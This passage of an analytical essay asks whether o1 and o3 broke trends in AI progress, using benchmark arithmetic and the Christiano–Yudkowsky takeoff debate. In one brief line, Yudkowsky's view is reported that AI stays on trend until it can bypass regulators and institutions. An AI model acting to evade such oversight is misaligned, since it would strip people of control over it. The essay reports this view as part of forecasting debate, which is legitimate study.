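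The AIME result can be reconciled with Ord, who attributed 92% of the gain on Mock AIME to longer thinking. He held the number of tokens fixed, while Gundlach and colleagues held the price fixed. A small new model can write a very long answer for less than an older, larger model charged for a short one. Longer thinking can therefore account for most of the gain without making the test much more expensive. Among the highest-scoring models alone, adjusting for price makes progress on AIME look faster, but that comparison includes only five models, too few to settle anything.

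Redwood Research estimates that current frontier models cost about 3% as much as people on tasks the models complete half the time, and that this share has not risen as models have taken on longer tasks. ARC Prize paid people $5 per puzzle. By my arithmetic, o3-preview's expensive run cost about 900 times that per puzzle, GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice that, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost less than a third of it.

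### Growing budgets in the earlier trend

AI Impacts counts the best result at each date, so o3-preview's 87.5% qualifies as a record despite its cost. For a fair comparison, the previous record should also be the best result achievable at any cost, but nobody had spent thousands of dollars per puzzle on a conventional model.

Chollet and colleagues estimate that Greenblatt's method would need millions of dollars to reach 85% on 100 puzzles. o3-preview scored 87.5% for $456,000. If "millions" means $2 million to $9 million, Greenblatt's method would cost 4 to 20 times as much. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, that works out to a lead of 0.6 to 1.9 years for o3-preview. The estimate extrapolates from 8,000 programs per puzzle to 100 million, so this comparison deserves little weight.

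o1's single-attempt lead on AIME falls below ten years if the earlier trend was at least 6.0 points a year instead of 5.59. GPT-4o gained about 2.3 points on AIME per tenfold increase in votes. At that rate, budgets growing by only about 1.5-fold a year would have added the missing 0.4 points. If budgets had grown 3- to 18-fold a year, like the cost of the highest-scoring models in Gundlach and colleagues' data, o1's lead would be 9.0 to 7.0 years.

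On ARC-AGI, Greenblatt's system gained about 3 points each time the number of programs doubled, or about 10 for each tenfold increase. If the budget per task grew about 3.5-fold a year, o3-preview's 56-year lead over the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4o would fall below ten years. For the 1,024-sample run, the budget would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year (arithmetic). Both figures assume that GPT-3 would have gained as much from extra attempts as GPT-4o did, but GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles and was much worse at writing programs. The AIME calculation has a similar weakness, because voting helps little when a model almost never finds the right answer. Developers could have spent more per problem on earlier models, though they would have gained much less from doing so.

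## What do the results imply for claims that AI progress is continuous?

When people call AI progress continuous, they can mean at least four things:

- no new system is far above the old trend (no level jump);
- the yearly rate of progress never rises for good (no slope change);
- a weaker version comes before every stronger one;
- AI's effects on the world never change suddenly.

A technology can meet some of these conditions but not others. In an example from AI Impacts, aeroplanes improved in small steps after 1903, but none crossed the Atlantic non-stop until 1919. That first crossing was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped even though weaker aeroplanes had existed for 16 years.

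o1 and o3 are good evidence against an unchanging yearly rate. They are weaker evidence of a level jump, because its size depends so much on the scale. Researchers had published weaker versions of o1's methods, but no published language model came close to its AIME score. Neither model tests the claim about effects on the world.

### Who believes what

The best-known dispute about whether AI progress is continuous is between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

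Christiano's main prediction is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That means growth averaging about 19% a year before growth of 100%. He also expects the most dangerous system to come after weaker versions that could do "practically the same thing".

Christiano's view allows progress to speed up. In one of his scenarios, AI doubles the speed of all AI research, does so again six months later, and again three months after that. Faster progress since 2024 is therefore consistent with his view. He also accepts that sudden jumps in capability happen, but thinks they become rarer as a field attracts money, because well-funded competitors have already made the easy improvements. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

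Yudkowsky grants that you can always find some precursor, but argues that one with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. For example, the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it got there, but a chain reaction dies out if each round of fission causes 0.999 times as many fissions as the last, and grows if it causes 1.001 times as many. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery, but they haven't got 10% of the way to the Moon. He expects world output to stay on trend until AI is powerful enough to bypass regulators and slow-moving institutions.

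AI Impacts measures jumps in level and treats changes in slope separately. In 2018, it concluded that none of the arguments it had examined gave a good reason to expect large discontinuities in AI more often than in other technologies, where they are rare. It doesn't claim that AI progress must be continuous.

Christiano has counted years of progress much as AI Impacts does. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he used the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five, so AlphaZero was 11 years ahead. Christiano subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and something for flaws in the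 ratings, which gave seven to nine years, then settled on about ten.

He didn't think this counted against his view, because few people had worked on Go. A ten-year jump by o1 would be harder for him to explain, because he had already described deep learning in 2021 as a typical industry that was scaling up predictably, and by 2024 several large companies were competing to build the best language model. o1's lead on AIME would be such a jump if measured in percentage points (about 11 years), but not if measured in log-odds (about one year).

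### The case for a break

Chollet's phrase "step-function increase" describes a jump in level, but his argument is about how o3 works. In ARC Prize's announcement, he compared a conventional language model to a library of millions of small programs learned from human writing, where a prompt retrieves a matching program and the model runs it. Such a model does badly on unfamiliar tasks because it can't combine stored programs into a new one. He suggested that o3 could combine them by searching through possible chains of thought while a second model rated how promising they were. If so, training a bigger GPT-4 would have enlarged the library without making the model able to combine the programs in it.

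Chollet admitted that this account of o3 was speculation. His narrower claim, that scaling conventional models wasn't enough, has held up well, since those models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in 2026. But a technology can need new ideas and still improve steadily if they arrive often enough. Chess programs, for example, changed a great deal between 1984 and 2018 without a jump equal to ten years of prior progress.

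The announcement also contains evidence against a discontinuity. Chollet noted that brute-force enumeration of programs could already solve up to 50% of ARC-AGI years earlier. Guided search wasn't new either, as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted in June 2023 that his company was working on it. Chollet also expected that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person would score over 95%. A system with a general ability to adapt to new tasks shouldn't score so much lower when the puzzles change.

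The change in slope is better evidence of a break. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as conventional ones on three of four measures. The main result was the same whether the analysis included all record-setting models or only the major releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. However, developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and long chains of thought within the same few months, so the trend can't show which mattered most.

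### The case for continuity

On the ECI, o1-mini was only about one or two years ahead of the trend. But Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's Go figures because he worried that people could look back and choose whichever metric "made things look predictable again". The same objection applies to the ECI, since Ho and colleagues published the method behind it in 2025, after o1's release. However, the ECI also shows a marked acceleration in 2024, so it does not make progress look entirely smooth.

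A second argument for continuity is that o3-preview's best ARC-AGI score cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. A system that expensive won't replace people who charge $5 per puzzle, so its effects should arrive gradually as the price falls. This argument is weaker for o1, which scored 74% on AIME with one attempt per problem and cost $1.31 per ARC puzzle at its high setting.

Within a year, other models matched o3-preview's best score for a small fraction of its cost. The abilities people could afford to use therefore improved more gradually than the best score did. Even so, a year gave anyone who had planned around the old trend little time to adjust.

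None of these results test Christiano's prediction about the economy. If world output grows by 5% a year, the figure Yudkowsky used in 2021, it takes about 14 years to double. An economy still growing at roughly that pace after o1 and o3 would be consistent with both views, because Christiano's four-year doubling could come later and Yudkowsky expects normal growth until the end.

### What came before o1

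Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published weaker versions of o1's main methods: long chains of thought, reinforcement learning and extra compute at answer time. They tested these methods mainly on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt, and the model wrote out its own steps before answering. This tripled the GSM8K score of PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, without further training.

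Two months later, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues added a majority vote among many attempts, which they called self-consistency. With 40 attempts per problem, PaLM solved about three quarters of GSM8K.

STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues also published in March 2022, is closer to how o1 learned. A model writes a chain of thought for each training problem, and the researchers train it on the chains that end in the right answer, then repeat the process. If the model fails a problem, they show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. STaR nearly doubled the score of GPT-J, a small model, compared with training it to give answers directly, but only to 10.7%.

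In May 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study of process supervision. People marked individual steps in a model's solutions as right or wrong, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those marks. Given 1,860 solutions to each problem, the second model chose a correct one more often than a model trained only on final answers.

In February 2024, the DeepSeekMath project applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model and raised its MATH score by about five points. In August 2024, a month before o1, Charlie Snell and colleagues studied how best to use test-time compute and found that adapting the method to each problem's difficulty matched the usual best-of-many approach with about a quarter of the compute. Extra compute also let a small model beat one 14 times larger on problems the small model sometimes solved,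 but it barely helped on the hardest problems.

| Method | Date | Test | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | GSM8K, PaLM | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Self-consistency, 40 attempts | March 2022 | GSM8K, PaLM | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| STaR | March 2022 | GSM8K, GPT-J | 5.8% | 10.7% |
| Process supervision, best of 1,860 | May 2023 | MATH, 500 problems | 72.4% | 78.2% |
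| Reinforcement learning in DeepSeekMath | February 2024 | MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |

#### A series or a gap?

On the easier tests, o1 fits a fairly regular series of results. In a statement that appears in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), Alexander Wei of OpenAI estimated that top human solvers need about 0.1 minutes per problem for GSM8K, 1 minute for MATH, 10 for AIME and 100 for the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems solved roughly three quarters of GSM8K in March 2022, of MATH in May 2023 and of AIME in September 2024, and five of the six olympiad problems in July 2025. By these dates, each tenfold increase in human time took 10 to 16 months, and o1 came at about the expected time.

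The MATH scores lead to a similar conclusion. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022 by majority vote, and process supervision reached 78.2% eleven months later. In log-odds, that is a rise of 1.38 a year. o1's 94.8% was a further gain of 1.63, and it came 1.29 years after the process-supervision result:

1.63 / 1.38 − 1.29 = −0.1 years (arithmetic)

o1 was almost exactly on the trend. However, the earlier records relied on many attempts per problem, whereas o1 needed only one. Three scores are also weak evidence of a trend, and the olympiad series depends on milestones chosen in hindsight.

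On AIME itself, scores jumped. None of the papers on these methods reported an AIME score, and voting added only about 4 points to GPT-4o's score. Nothing published before September 2024 suggested that reinforcement learning could add more than 60 points. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that scores can jump even when each method is similar to the one before it.

OpenAI had weaker versions of o1 internally. Each point on its chart of AIME accuracy during o1's training shows the score of a less-trained version, although even the weakest, at about 33%, scored more than 20 points above GPT-4o. The public could not see these versions until OpenAI announced the finished model. Christiano's claim that weaker versions come first therefore holds much better for OpenAI's internal progress on AIME than for the public record.

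### Release dates and secrecy

Christiano expects AI's usefulness to rise smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". o1 is a good example. OpenAI published scores for both o1-preview and o1 on 12 September 2024, but sold only o1-preview until 5 December. If one counts announcements, the AIME record rose from 9.3% to 74.4% in one step, worth 11.3 years in percentage points. If one counts products, and assumes that the December model also scored 74.4%, there were two steps:

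- o1-preview was 6.0 years ahead of the old trend;
- o1 was (74.4 − 44.6) / 5.59 − 0.23 = 5.1 years ahead of o1-preview at the old rate (arithmetic).

The improvement is the same, but neither step reaches ten years.

A delayed release creates a discontinuity if the company's secret models improve faster than the public ones. Delay alone doesn't, because AI Impacts' formula subtracts the time that passed. Suppose the secret models start level with the public record and gain three points a month while the record gains one. If the company releases a model after one month, it is two points ahead of the record, or two months of public progress. If the company waits six months, the model is 12 points ahead, or a full year of public progress, even though the company's progress was just as smooth.

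More frequent releases can have the opposite effect and make progress look faster than it was. Epoch AI still found the acceleration when it drew straight lines between successive records and used the daily values, which kept busy periods from getting extra weight.

Public scores can be months behind what laboratories have achieved. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal-level results on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the organisers certified Google's result, while OpenAI had tested its model without entering. OpenAI said it would not release a model this good at mathematics for several months. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models already on sale, fully solved one of the medium problems and earned partial credit on two others.

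A public jump combines the smaller steps a laboratory took in private, so progress looks more abrupt from outside the laboratory than from inside. However, governments and other companies may get no warning before the public jump.

### A surprising result without a large jump

Those olympiad results also settled a bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano wrote that losing might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. A later comment on the post says Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

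The result is still only weak evidence about whether progress was continuous. Christiano had pointed out in advance that there was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate and that companies had invested little in theorem proving. He expected a loss to show mainly that his intuition about mathematics was wrong.

The 2025 IMO gold medals were a small step beyond existing systems, as Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains. Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team, rated the five problems that the models solved at 25 or lower on his difficulty scale, and the sixth at 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or lower. Epoch AI concluded that the new models had mainly become more reliable, since each got only one submission and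 made no logical errors on those five problems.

A medal has a fixed cut-off, so a small improvement can be enough to win one. The date surprised people who made their forecasts in 2021, but someone following the models of early 2025 had much less reason to be surprised.

### Is ten years the right threshold?

AI Impacts designed its ten-year threshold for technologies such as ships and bridges, whose records often cover a century or more. AI advances much further in ten years. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows by a factor of about one million in ten years (4¹⁰). A single model would need an extremely large improvement in method to match the effect of that growth. Finding no ten-year jump on a scale like the ECI is therefore weak evidence that progress was continuous.

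The threshold can also miss a great deal of progress. Nineteen months after o1-mini, another model reached the ECI score that o1-mini would have needed to be ten years ahead. In under two years, models had made more than ten years of progress at the rate from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about five years at the faster rate for conventional models (arithmetic). No single model had to make a ten-year jump, because each new record only had to be somewhat better than the last.

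The threshold has the opposite problem on tests where older models scored near zero, because the long period of near-zero scores can by itself push the count of years of prior progress above ten.

A two-year threshold is closer to the pace of the field. It would count AlexNet, at about three years, as a discontinuity, which fits the way many researchers remember it. But the results for o1 and o3 are too close to two years to classify with confidence. o1-mini's lead on the ECI was 0.9 to 2.0 years, depending on the rate, and o3-preview was 2.2 years ahead of all earlier programs on ARC-AGI. The uncertainty in GPT-4's ECI score alone could put o1-mini on either side of the threshold. With a one-year threshold, small errors in old scores would matter even more.

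Another test is whether a new score falls outside the range expected from earlier scores. This range is wider when the data are noisy, so the test doesn't require the same number of years of progress for every technology. By this test, the full o1 broke the ECI trend for conventional models, but o1-mini did not.
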